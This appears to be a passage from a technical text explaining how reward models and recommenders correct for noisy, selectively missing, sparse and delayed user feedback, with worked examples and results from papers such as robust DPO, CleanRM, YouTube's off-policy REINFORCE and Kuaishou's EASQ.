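C(up) = [(1 − b) L(up) − a L(down)] / (1 − a − b)

C(down) = [(1 − a) L(down) − b L(up)] / (1 − a − b).

The reward model in the earlier example predicts a thumbs-up with probability 0.8, so its ordinary losses are 0.22 for a thumbs-up and 1.61 for a thumbs-down. With a = b = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07. If the user really did approve, the recorded rating is a thumbs-up 80% of the time and a thumbs-down 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, the same loss that the true rating would have produced. Any single rating may still be wrong, but the errors cancel over many ratings. The corrected loss is less stable, however, because dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies chance variation, and this effect grows with the amount of noise.

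The same correction works for comparisons. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. Let L be the DPO loss when the log has the right winner and L′ the loss with winner and loser swapped. Their corrected loss is

[(1 − e) L − e L′] / (1 − 2e).

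An older variant, conservative DPO, adds e L′ instead of subtracting it and leaves out the division. This discourages overconfidence in any comparison but doesn't remove the bias. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that the corrected method needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

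They tested the method on a small language model that completes film reviews. An existing sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is, served as the true reward. After they flipped 40% of the training comparisons, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The corrected version reached 0.99, as high as DPO trained on clean data. When they instead applied the correction to a reward model and then trained the policy with reinforcement learning, the average rose from 0.78 to 0.94. These are the best conditions the method could have, because the flips were random and occurred at a single rate, and they had removed the close comparisons beforehand.

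Most corrections of this kind require the flip rates, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this requirement as the bottleneck in using them. In practice, both Natarajan's and Chowdhury's teams tune the rate by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data.

The other obstacle is that a correction with one set of rates for all content can't undo a reversal, because it widens the gaps between scores without changing their order. Suppose engineers notice errors in the ratings of the unwelcome and flattering answers and assume a uniform flip rate of 0.15. Inverting the formula lowers the unwelcome answer's score from 0.42 to 0.39 and leaves the flattering answer's at 0.5, so the flattering answer's lead grows from 8 points to 11.

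*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) showed that the algebra extends to flip rates that vary from item to item. Learning those rates, however, requires information from outside the noisy ratings, because different error rates can produce the same recorded ratings. For example, a recorded approval rate of 0.42 could come from a true rate of 0.42 with no errors, 0.6 with 30% of approvals lost, or 0.84 with half of them lost.

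### Adding a few trusted labels

One source of outside information is a small set of ratings that someone, such as an expert, has checked. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) uses such a set to estimate separate flip rates for every answer.

1. A small network reads a prompt and an answer and guesses two flip rates, a and b, for that answer.
2. The method uses the guesses to work back from each recorded rating r (1 or 0) to an estimate of the true one, (r − b)/(1 − a − b).
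3. It compares these estimates with the trusted ratings of similar answers. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way of matching one collection of points to another. Here a match is cheap if the two answers have similar content and similar ratings.
4. Training adjusts the network's guesses until the total cost of matching is as low as possible.
5. Engineers then train the reward model with Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, using each answer's own flip rates.

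In the reversal example, a perfect network would estimate a = 0.3 and b = 0 for the unwelcome answer. Each thumbs-up for that answer would then count as 1/0.7 = 1.43 and each thumbs-down as 0. The average would be 0.42 × 1.43 = 0.6, so the helpful answer would rank first again.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of rated answers. They kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and flipped some of the others at rates that varied with the answer. They measured how much of the variation in the clean test labels each reward model explained (R²). A negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

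| Reward model | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best rival method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the gain came from letting the rate vary. CleanRM's advantage over the best competing method is smaller and depends on the measure. Several other methods have a lower mean absolute error on each dataset. The better reward models still produced safer assistants. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each reward, an automatic judge rated 79% of its responses to a standard set of attacks as safe with CleanRM, 75% with TrainRef and 67% with no correction.

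These results show that the method can recover flips that researchers introduced. It is less clear whether it can recover real users' errors, because the trusted labels have to include the kinds of answer that users misjudge. A checked set of recipes and spelling questions, for example, would not show how people rate bad news. The trusted labels must also be correct. UltraFeedback's "clean" labels are scores that GPT-4 assigned, so on that dataset the reward model learned to match GPT-4's scores.

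### Three annotators per comparison

A cheaper way to check a rating is to ask other people to rate the same thing. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta tried this while developing chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators independently judged the same pairs of replies from real conversations on how engaging they were. The researchers then built three training sets: one with only the pairs all three annotators agreed on, one with every judgement, including the contradictory ones, and one with a single randomly chosen judgement per pair.

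Two kinds of reward model were trained on each set. A pointwise model scores each reply separately, while a pairwise model reads both replies and picks the better one. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators on held-out pairs, measured first against single randomly chosen judgements and then against unanimous ones.

| Training data | Pointwise, single key | Pointwise, unanimous key | Pairwise, single key | Pairwise, unanimous key |
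|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Reward models trained on single judgements were about as good as those trained on unanimous ones. However, most of the models' improvement did not show up when they were tested against single judgements. They gained about 4 to 6 points when tested against unanimous judgements, but against single judgements the pairwise models gained only 1.5 to 2.4 points and the pointwise models gained almost nothing.

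Random errors in the training labels largely cancel because the model fits many examples at once. Errors in the test labels instead multiply every measured gain by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If annotators pick the wrong reply 30% of the time, a real gain of 4 points is measured as 1.6, which is easy to mistake for chance.

Keeping only unanimous pairs removes most random errors. If each of three annotators errs independently 20% of the time, all three are right on 51.2% of pairs and all wrong on 0.8%, so about 1.5% of unanimous labels are mistaken. This filter does not remove errors that the annotators share, such as a common taste for flattery. It also excludes the close calls, which makes unanimous pairs easier than average, so 71% overstates how well the model would do on everyday pairs.

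With a fixed budget, it is sensible to buy one judgement per pair for training and several per pair for testing. Nie and colleagues warn that this may not hold for factual questions, where training may also need stricter agreement. Their annotators judged engagingness, which is a matter of taste, so some of the "errors" were probably differences of opinion.

### When people want different things

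Methods for correcting noise assume that every answer has one true rating. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two replies to someone in difficulty, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They say the true preference may be for the practical reply, in which case an annotator who chooses reassurance adds noise. But some people in difficulty do want reassurance, and correcting their ratings would override their actual preference.

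Averaging the ratings is no safer. Suppose half of an assistant's users are experts and half are beginners, with these approval rates:

| Answer | Experts | Beginners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and technical | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Long and basic | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Something in between | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

A reward model that can't distinguish the two groups gives its highest score to the answer in between, which is neither group's favourite. If the prompt or the earlier conversation showed which group the user belonged to, the assistant could reach 0.9 with everybody.

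Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. They vote against answers that mention the grants, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This is slightly more convenient for most users but greatly harms students who can't afford college without the grants.

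Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when hidden context affects the comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers in the pool. Suppose that 60% of users rank a brief answer first, a detailed one second and a list of links last, while the other 40% rank the detailed answer first, the links second and the brief answer last. The model ranks the detailed answer first, with a Borda count of 70% against 60% for the brief one, even though most users prefer the brief answer.

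- The brief answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6.
- The detailed answer beats the brief one 40% of the time and the links always, so its average is 0.7.

The reward model therefore scores the detailed answer highest, although most users prefer the brief one. If the engineers had left the links out of the pool, the brief answer would have scored highest. So the ranking of two answers can depend on what else the annotators compared.

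A better algorithm cannot fully solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to identify which answer is best for people on average. Ratings on a scale carry some information about how strongly people feel, and averaging accurate ratings would favour the Pell Grant answer. However, averaging would also give more influence to people with the most extreme views, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

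Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores rather than a single one. The range widens where votes conflict in ways the text can't explain, which serves as a warning. In a test on a public Anthropic dataset, annotators had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The model had no labels showing which standard applied, but the method detected that the data mixed two standards. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% on the two combined.

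Engineers can also use the range directly by giving each answer a score near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The best version of the new method did so 13% of the time, but its accuracy in judging helpfulness was about two percentage points lower. This cautious rule suits safety, where one strong objection may be enough to reject an answer. It is harder to justify where groups merely have different tastes, because it penalises any answer people disagree about.

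### Deliberate mis-rating

When a reward model works like a voting rule, users can also gain from tactical voting. In the example of the three answers, the 60% who want brief answers could still report the brief answer as their first choice but falsely claim to prefer the links over the detailed answer. The detailed answer's average would then fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and the brief answer would win.

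Some people give false ratings out of boredom or malice. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies how to limit the damage. In the paper's simulation, users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from 200 of these labels, about ten per user. When half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the classifier's error rate was 31%, compared with 4% without trolls.

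The researchers' filters first divide the data into parts. For each part, they train a model on the other parts and compare its predictions with the users' labels. A filter can then discard individual labels that differ from the predictions, or all the labels of users whose labels differ too often. It can also do both, removing those users first and then the differing labels of those who remain.

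| Filter | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with trolls who mark only subtly unsafe messages, always as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Discard suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helps because trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly. But discarding a user also discards any good labels they gave, which is why the combined filter does best against ordinary trolls. When everyone is honest, the filters raise the error slightly, from 4% to 5% or 6%.

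In the simulation in the right-hand column, filtering gave worse results than not filtering. Nobody labelled the subtly unsafe messages correctly, so the model had no examples from which to learn that the trolls were wrong. A small set of trusted labels could supply such examples.

Ju and colleagues also studied the public release of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged 31% of the messages sent to it to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. On a sample of 527 messages, scores that also used the sender's other messages identified the bad ones better than scores based on single messages. The test covered people's messages rather than their ratings, so it supports the use of user records only indirectly. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) nevertheless described a plan to filter the chatbot's future training data by user, giving less weight to low-quality or malicious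 feedback.

Such filters identify people who disagree with a model trained mostly on everyone else. That is reasonable for labels such as "unsafe", on which honest people largely agree. On questions of taste or need, however, a sincere minority looks the same as trolls. For example, low-income students who kept voting for information about Pell Grants would seem unreliable, and a filter that removed them would discard the votes of the only users who knew how useful that information was. A fairer test judges raters only on items with a known correct answer. Ju and colleagues tested their paid workers this way. They included a conversation whose correct label they already knew and discarded all the work of anyone who mislabeled it.

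## Bias from who answers and what they are shown

The average rating can be badly wrong even if every rating is accurate and honest, because the people who rate differ from those who don't, and users can rate only what the system shows them. Statisticians call this selection bias. It comes from missing ratings, unlike label noise, which is error in the ratings users give.

Suppose an app surveys 1,000 users:

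| Opinion | Users | Share who answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Content | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Angry | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Of the 66 answers, all honest, 26 are positive, so the app records 39% satisfaction although 80% of its users are pleased. Surveying a million users would narrow the margin of error but still give 39%.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The standard correction weights each answer by 1 divided by its propensity, which here is the probability that the user answers. A delighted user answers one time in ten, so each answer from a delighted user counts for ten users. Each answer from a content user counts for 100 users, and each answer from an angry user counts for five. The positive answers then count for 20 × 10 + 6 × 100 = 800 users and the negative ones for 40 × 5 = 200, which recovers the true figure of 80% positive.

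This works because the example supplies the response rates. A company sees only 66 answers and 934 non-responses. It would see the same log if 303 users were delighted, 91 content and 606 angry, and all three groups answered at a rate of 6.6%. Then 39% would be correct. Willingness to answer may depend on the opinion the survey measures, so the company can't tell from the log which population it has. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

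Engineers therefore estimate response rates from what they know about everyone, such as a user's device or past activity. The correction is complete only if, among users who look alike on these features, the pleased and the angry are equally likely to answer. Suppose the survey asks about a film, and the app knows who finished it:

- 740 users finished it (190 delighted, 500 content, 50 angry). At the response rates above, 34 of them answer, 24 positively.
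- 260 gave up (10 delighted, 100 content, 150 angry). Of these, 32 answer, 2 positively.

Scaling each group's answers up to the group's size gives 740 × 24/34 + 260 × 2/32 = 539 pleased users, or 54%. That is better than 39% but still far from 80%.

Large weights also make the estimate unstable. If three content users answer instead of six, the estimated number of content users drops from 600 to 300. Engineers often cap the weights to limit such swings, which adds some bias. With a cap of 20, the six content answers count for 120 users, and the estimate falls from 80% to 62%.

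### Satisfaction surveys

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) applied this weighting to a large commercial recommender. The recommender's surveys asked people to rate something they had recently watched or read. About 2% answered, and satisfied users answered more often. Because the recommender ranks items partly by predicted satisfaction, a model trained only on these answers could distort what everyone sees.

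The researchers built one neural network with two branches on top of a shared lower part that processes information about the user, the item and the context.

- The response branch predicts whether a user will answer. It learns from every survey shown. Silences outnumbered answers by about 49 to 1, so the team trained it on equal numbers of each and then rescaled its predictions to match the true rate.
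- The satisfaction branch predicts the rating. It learns from the answered surveys, each weighted by 1 divided by the predicted response probability. The team capped these weights using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predictions.

The new model predicted ratings more accurately than an unweighted model where a response was unlikely, and no less accurately elsewhere. In an A/B test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most in the groups with the lowest response rates and rose slightly in the group with the highest. However, the offline comparison could check predictions only against ratings from people who had answered, and the response branch relies on observable features, so the correction may be as incomplete as in the film example.

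The direction of the bias varies between products. Angry users answer most often in the worked example, but satisfied users answered most often in Christakopoulou and colleagues' data. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) likewise found that customers who left no rating after a support chat probably had worse experiences than those who left one. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction to every survey.

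*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that a new version of a product can change who answers the survey, so random assignment in an A/B test doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a redesign makes nobody happier but raises the response rate of contented users from 1% to 3%. Then 18 of them answer instead of 6, and measured satisfaction rises from 39% to 49%. *USM* (2024) used a model of survey response to train a recommender and to adjust its A/B results. In its tests, survey reports of sexual content fell by 1.44% and reports of inappropriate content by 3.53%.

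The rules for showing a survey can also introduce selection bias. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a one-tap question that Kuaishou shows on about 0.5% of video views. It appears only after the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that the answer reflects real viewing. This rule excludes people who swipe away before then because they dislike the video. Fewer than 2% of viewers shown the question answer it, and the researchers treat their answers as true satisfaction.

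### What users never saw

A user who doesn't click on an item may dislike it or may never have looked at it. People look more often at the top of a list, which creates position bias. A simple model is

click rate = chance that the user looks at the position × chance of a click once the user has looked.

Suppose all users look at the first position in a list and 20% look at the fifth. An item that 30% of users click when they see it gets a 6% click rate in fifth place, while an item that 10% click when they see it gets a 10% click rate in first place. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who look at that position restores the right order. Engineers can estimate these shares by randomly swapping items between positions for a small fraction of users.

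Reweighting clicks doesn't help with items the recommender never showed, because those items have no clicks. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) adapted a two-stage method from the economist James Heckman. One model predicts whether an item gets shown, and a second uses that prediction to correct its estimate of the item's appeal. The method ranked items more accurately than earlier corrections, especially where position bias was moderate or absent. It still has to extrapolate from items users saw to items they didn't.

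Exposure bias can compound, because a recommender's choices determine what data it learns from next. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, simulated ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy favoured the worst items and showed item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without correction, training gives each item a share of recommendations proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. Item 10 then gets under 5% of recommendations, the same share as item 1. The new policy earns 5.5 points on average, while always showing item 10 would earn 10. An item that the old policy never showed would get no recommendations, however good it was.

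### Off-policy correction

Chen and colleagues dealt with this problem at YouTube, whose recommender they trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The algorithm needs actions drawn from the current policy, π, but YouTube's logs came from a mixture of older policies, β. Off-policy correction multiplies each logged action by the ratio of the two probabilities:

gradient of average reward = average over logs of [ π(a|s)/β(a|s) × R × gradient of log π(a|s) ].

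If the old policies showed a documentary 2% of the time and the new one would show it 10% of the time, each logged showing counts five times. If a music video goes from 40% to 10%, each logged showing counts as a quarter. The reweighted logs then match, on average, what the new policy would have produced. In the simulation, the corrected policy learned to choose item 10.

The correction requires β, which YouTube could not log directly because many recommenders had contributed to the data and some always made the same choice in the same situation. To estimate β, the team trained an extra output of the network to predict which video the older systems would pick.

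The ratio can become very large when the old policies rarely took an action. The exact correction for a sequence of recommendations multiplies the ratios from every step. Ten ratios of 1.5 give a weight of 58, and ten of 0.5 give 0.001, so a few sequences can dominate training. Chen and colleagues kept only the current step's ratio, accepting a small bias. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) instead multiplies the ratios over several steps.

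YouTube also capped each ratio at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced watch time by 0.52%, possibly because the policy overfitted to a few logged recommendations that had done well by luck. This problem is worse when signals are rare. In *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021), the correction improved predictions of clicks but not of purchases, which were much rarer.

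In YouTube's first A/B test of the correction, the share of candidate videos from outside the most recommended ones nearly tripled. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but watch time did not change significantly. The standard formula is designed to find the single best video, but YouTube shows a whole page. The team therefore multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos drawn and π is the video's probability of being picked on each draw. With K = 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a video with a probability of 1% and 0.08 for one at 30%. Training therefore stops promoting a video once it is almost certain to be on the page, leaving room for others. This version raised watch time by 0.85%.

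Off-policy correction improves a policy's performance on its reward, whatever that reward is. Chen and colleagues took the increase in videos watched as a sign that users enjoyed them more, but content that makes people want to keep watching can produce the same increase without more enjoyment.

Reweighting logged feedback cannot correct for actions that the old policies never tried, so a recommender also needs some randomness. YouTube kept the most probable videos and filled the rest of the page by sampling at random from other likely candidates. When the team served 5% of users this way and trained on their reactions, watch time rose by 0.07%.

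### Doubly robust estimates

Engineers can also train a model to predict the missing ratings, but any errors in its predictions then carry over to the average. Doubly robust estimation uses the observed ratings to correct those errors. For a survey,

estimate = average prediction + average of [ (answer − prediction) / propensity ],

where both averages cover all users, and the second term is zero for those who didn't answer.

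Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of satisfaction for each of the 1,000 users in the first example. With the true response rates, the correction is (800 × 0.3 − 200 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.10, which raises the estimate to the true 80%. If the predictions had been right for every user, the correction would have been zero even with wrong response rates. The estimate is therefore right if either the predictions or the response rates are right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. Predicting 70% for everyone and assuming that everyone answers at a rate of 6.6% again gives 39%.

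This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for voluntary ratings, because both models usually learn from the same log. A predictor trained on the 66 answers will tend to reproduce their 39%, and the log doesn't show how response rates depend on opinion.

To evaluate a new policy, engineers average the predictions over its choices and replace 1/propensity with the ratio π/β. More accurate predictions leave smaller errors for the ratios to magnify, but extreme ratios remain a problem. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes the simpler remedy of subtracting a constant from every reward before weighting and adding it back afterwards. This gave lower errors than doubly robust estimation in simulated recommendation tasks when the constant was chosen to minimise variance.

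### Assistants, whose answers are nearly unique

The correction for who rates can be applied fairly directly to assistants, because it requires only the probability that a user reacts to an answer. *CausalRM*, a method from March 2026, weights the training examples for a reward model by the inverse of that probability.

Implicit signals are harder to correct because most of them have no negative version. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies users who copy an assistant's answer. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good conversational reply, so an uncopied answer may be one the user liked. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability that the user likes an answer and the probability that they would copy it if they liked it. If these are 60% and 30%, the user copies the answer 18% of the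 time, and the chance that an uncopied answer was liked is 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.82 = 51%. The reward model trains on this 51% instead of treating the answer as disliked.

The table gives each reward model's R² on the three datasets that Pan and colleagues used to test CleanRM.

| Reward model | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every uncopied answer counts as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
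| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The two standard corrections helped little and sometimes made results worse, because they still treated uncopied answers as disliked. Other methods designed for data without clear negatives came within 0.03 to 0.05 of ImplicitRM. But the researchers simulated the copying, and real logs may not be enough to separate the probability that a user likes an answer from the probability that they copy an answer they like. An 18% copy rate fits users liking 60% of answers and copying 30% of those equally as well as liking 30% and copying 60%, and swapping the two probabilities leaves the method's equations unchanged. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it has already estimated these probabilities correctly.

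Off-policy ratios work poorly when applied to an assistant's whole answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model gives each token of a logged 300-token answer a 2% lower probability than the old model did, the ratio for the whole answer is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002. If each probability is 2% higher, the ratio is about 380. An assistant may also never write the same long answer twice, whereas a recommender can show the same video to millions of people. Developers can record the exact probabilities of their own models' answers, which YouTube could not do for its recommendations, but this doesn't make the ratios less extreme.

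Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, show how this undermines doubly robust estimates. When nearly all ratios are close to zero, the correction term vanishes and the predictor's errors remain. Their alternative uses human ratings of an old model's answers to evaluate a new model, by matching answers with similar meanings:

1. Several small language models act as judges and score both sets of answers.
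2. Another model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, with similar texts close together.
3. Optimal transport gives more weight to the rated answers that most resemble the new model's answers.
4. The estimate is the judges' average score for the new answers, plus the weighted average gap between human and judge scores on the old ones.

The researchers used this method to estimate how often people would prefer a model's answers to those of other models. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

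| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios alone | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust with ratios | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Judges with an unweighted human correction | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |

The advantage is clear for the two GPT models, but OTROPE's error for Claude varied widely between runs. The method also assumes that judges make similar mistakes on similar texts. This assumption could fail for two medical answers that differ only in the dose, which would look almost identical although one might be dangerous. OTROPE also corrects for changes in the answers but not for which users chose to rate them.

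Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model as the policy changes, using ratios for whole answers to give more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy would be likely to write. To keep the weights stable, they raise each one to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. In one summarisation test, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 59.6% with standard training to 71.7%. But penalising drift from a more recent version of the policy, without retraining the reward model, reached 67.5%, so the ratios probably account for only a small part of the gain.

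Ratios work better when the system chooses from a short list. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) learns which prompt to give a language model for each user, so it needs probabilities only for the prompts. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies the same idea to a coaching assistant's choice of tool and style. Its doubly robust estimate corrects for both kinds of selection at once:

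estimate = average of [ prediction for the new policy + (π/β) × (rating − prediction for the logged action) / probability of a rating ],

where the second term is again zero if the user gave no rating. The researchers capped the ratios at 50. They treated each turn of a conversation as a separate decision, so the estimate doesn't capture how a coaching style affects the user weeks later.

Developers who collect fresh data for each new version, as Cursor does, can avoid most of this reweighting, but they still have to correct for which users choose to react.

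## Learning from ratings that are rare or come late

Weighting can correct for who rates, but it doesn't add ratings. Feedback is scarce when users rate few outputs, and it is delayed when the outcome that matters comes weeks later. These problems need different remedies, because collecting data from more users reduces scarcity but not delay. Even if a million people discover a podcast today, a company has to wait two months to see whether they still follow it.

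### The cost of a rare signal

Suppose users react to 0.1% of an assistant's messages, about as often as users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart, and a new version would raise that rate by a tenth, to 0.11%. The developer wants an A/B test with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting this rise) at the 5% significance level, and needs to know how many messages each arm requires.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates and n the number of messages per arm. The observed difference between the arms varies by chance, with a standard error of

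SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ).

The test counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 SE. In repeated tests, the observed difference would be larger than p₂ − p₁ − 0.84 SE 80% of the time. The test therefore has 80% power when p₂ − p₁ − 0.84 SE equals 1.96 SE, so the true difference must be 2.80 SE. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × 0.0021 / 0.0001² ≈ 1.6 million.

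Those 1.6 million messages would bring in only about 1,600 reactions in one arm and 1,800 in the other. If users reacted to 10% of messages, about 15,000 messages per arm would be enough. At the original reaction rate, detecting a 5% rise instead of a 10% rise would take roughly four times as many messages, or 6.4 million. The formula also treats every message as independent, but messages from the same user tend to get similar reactions, so a real test needs more messages.

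A large company can run such a test, but scarce feedback also slows training. A policy-gradient update is multiplied by the reward, so if only messages that get reactions earn a reward, 999 in 1,000 messages don't directly change the policy. Survey answers can be even rarer. Kuaishou's one-tap question gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 video views.

### Predicting the missing answers

Imputation fills in missing ratings with predictions. Engineers train a model on the few outputs that users rated, use it to predict ratings for the rest, and include those predictions in the reward. This adds no new information about what users think, but it lets each rating inform the reward for similar outputs. If several viewers complain about videos with misleading titles, the model can lower its predictions for similar videos that nobody has rated.

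Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, tested this on a large commercial platform. They first examined more than two million survey answers and found that completion was a poor substitute for asking users, because people who had finished the same proportion of an item often gave it very different ratings.

Their recommender used the REINFORCE algorithm with off-policy correction. They added a second output, the imputation head, to its neural network:

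1. The network's shared lower layers summarise the user's history and context.
2. The policy head uses this summary to choose items.
3. The imputation head uses the same summary, plus information about the item, to predict whether the user would give it four or five stars out of five. It learns from the survey answers but can't alter the shared layers, so a few answers can't disrupt the recommender.
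4. The policy head trains on engagement alone until the imputation head is accurate enough. After that, the predictions enter its reward.

Most survey answers were positive, so a model could have achieved high accuracy by predicting satisfaction for everything. The team gave each negative answer three to five times the weight of a positive one, then recalibrated the predictions because the extra weight distorts probabilities. With a weight of three and no recalibration, the predicted satisfaction for an item that satisfies 80% of users would be 80/(80 + 3 × 20) = 57%. However, the team recalibrated to the people who answered the survey, so the predictions could still be biased by differences in response rates.

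The simplest way to use predicted satisfaction is to add it to the engagement reward, but a long enough viewing can then make up for low satisfaction. Christakopoulou and colleagues multiplied the two instead. Suppose viewers watch one video for 20 minutes with a predicted satisfaction of 0.5, and another for 12 minutes with 0.9. Adding ranks the first video higher (20.5 to 12.9), while multiplying ranks the second higher (10.8 to 10).

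| Reward | Longer video | More satisfying video |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 20 | 12 |
| Minutes × predicted satisfaction | 10 | 10.8 |
| The same, but zero if the prediction is below 0.75 | 0 | 10.8 |

In live tests, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Over more than a month, the version with the 0.75 cut-off increased satisfying engagement by 0.23% and reduced unsatisfying engagement by 0.93% compared with a recommender trained on engagement alone. A 2025 conference version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, reports the same results.

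Those two figures depend on another model's predictions of satisfaction, because real answers were too rare to measure it directly. The other results are more convincing. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Users also dismissed 3.03% fewer items, even though the imputation head was not trained on dismissals.

"Reward shaping" usually means adding intermediate rewards to make a distant goal easier to learn. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses it this way to improve the intermediate reasoning of a model that predicts how satisfied people are with AI-written search summaries. Christakopoulou and colleagues' reward changes the goal itself, from engagement to engagement that users say they value.

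### Questionnaires in continuous training

In January 2026, Li and colleagues at Kuaishou objected that imputation systems learn satisfaction in a separate offline stage and so adapt slowly to new answers. The objection is only partly fair to the Google system, which trained both heads together on data less than a day old. But sparse answers can also have too little influence in continuous training, because behavioural data vastly outnumber them. To prevent this, Kuaishou's method, EASQ, gives the answers their own part of the network.

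- The main branch ranks videos and learns from behaviour such as watching and liking.
- A satisfaction branch learns from pairs of videos with different questionnaire answers and scores the better-rated one higher. It trains a small set of extra parameters, known as a LoRA module, and leaves the main network unchanged.
- The main branch can read the LoRA module's output, but behavioural data can't change the module. Clicks therefore can't drown out what it learned from the questionnaires.
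- A DPO loss then pushes the main branch to rank the better-rated video higher. The loss is larger when the main branch separates the two videos less clearly than the satisfaction branch does.

DPO normally compares the policy with a frozen reference model. EASQ uses the satisfaction branch as the reference, so the reference changes as new answers arrive. Only the main branch ranks videos for users.

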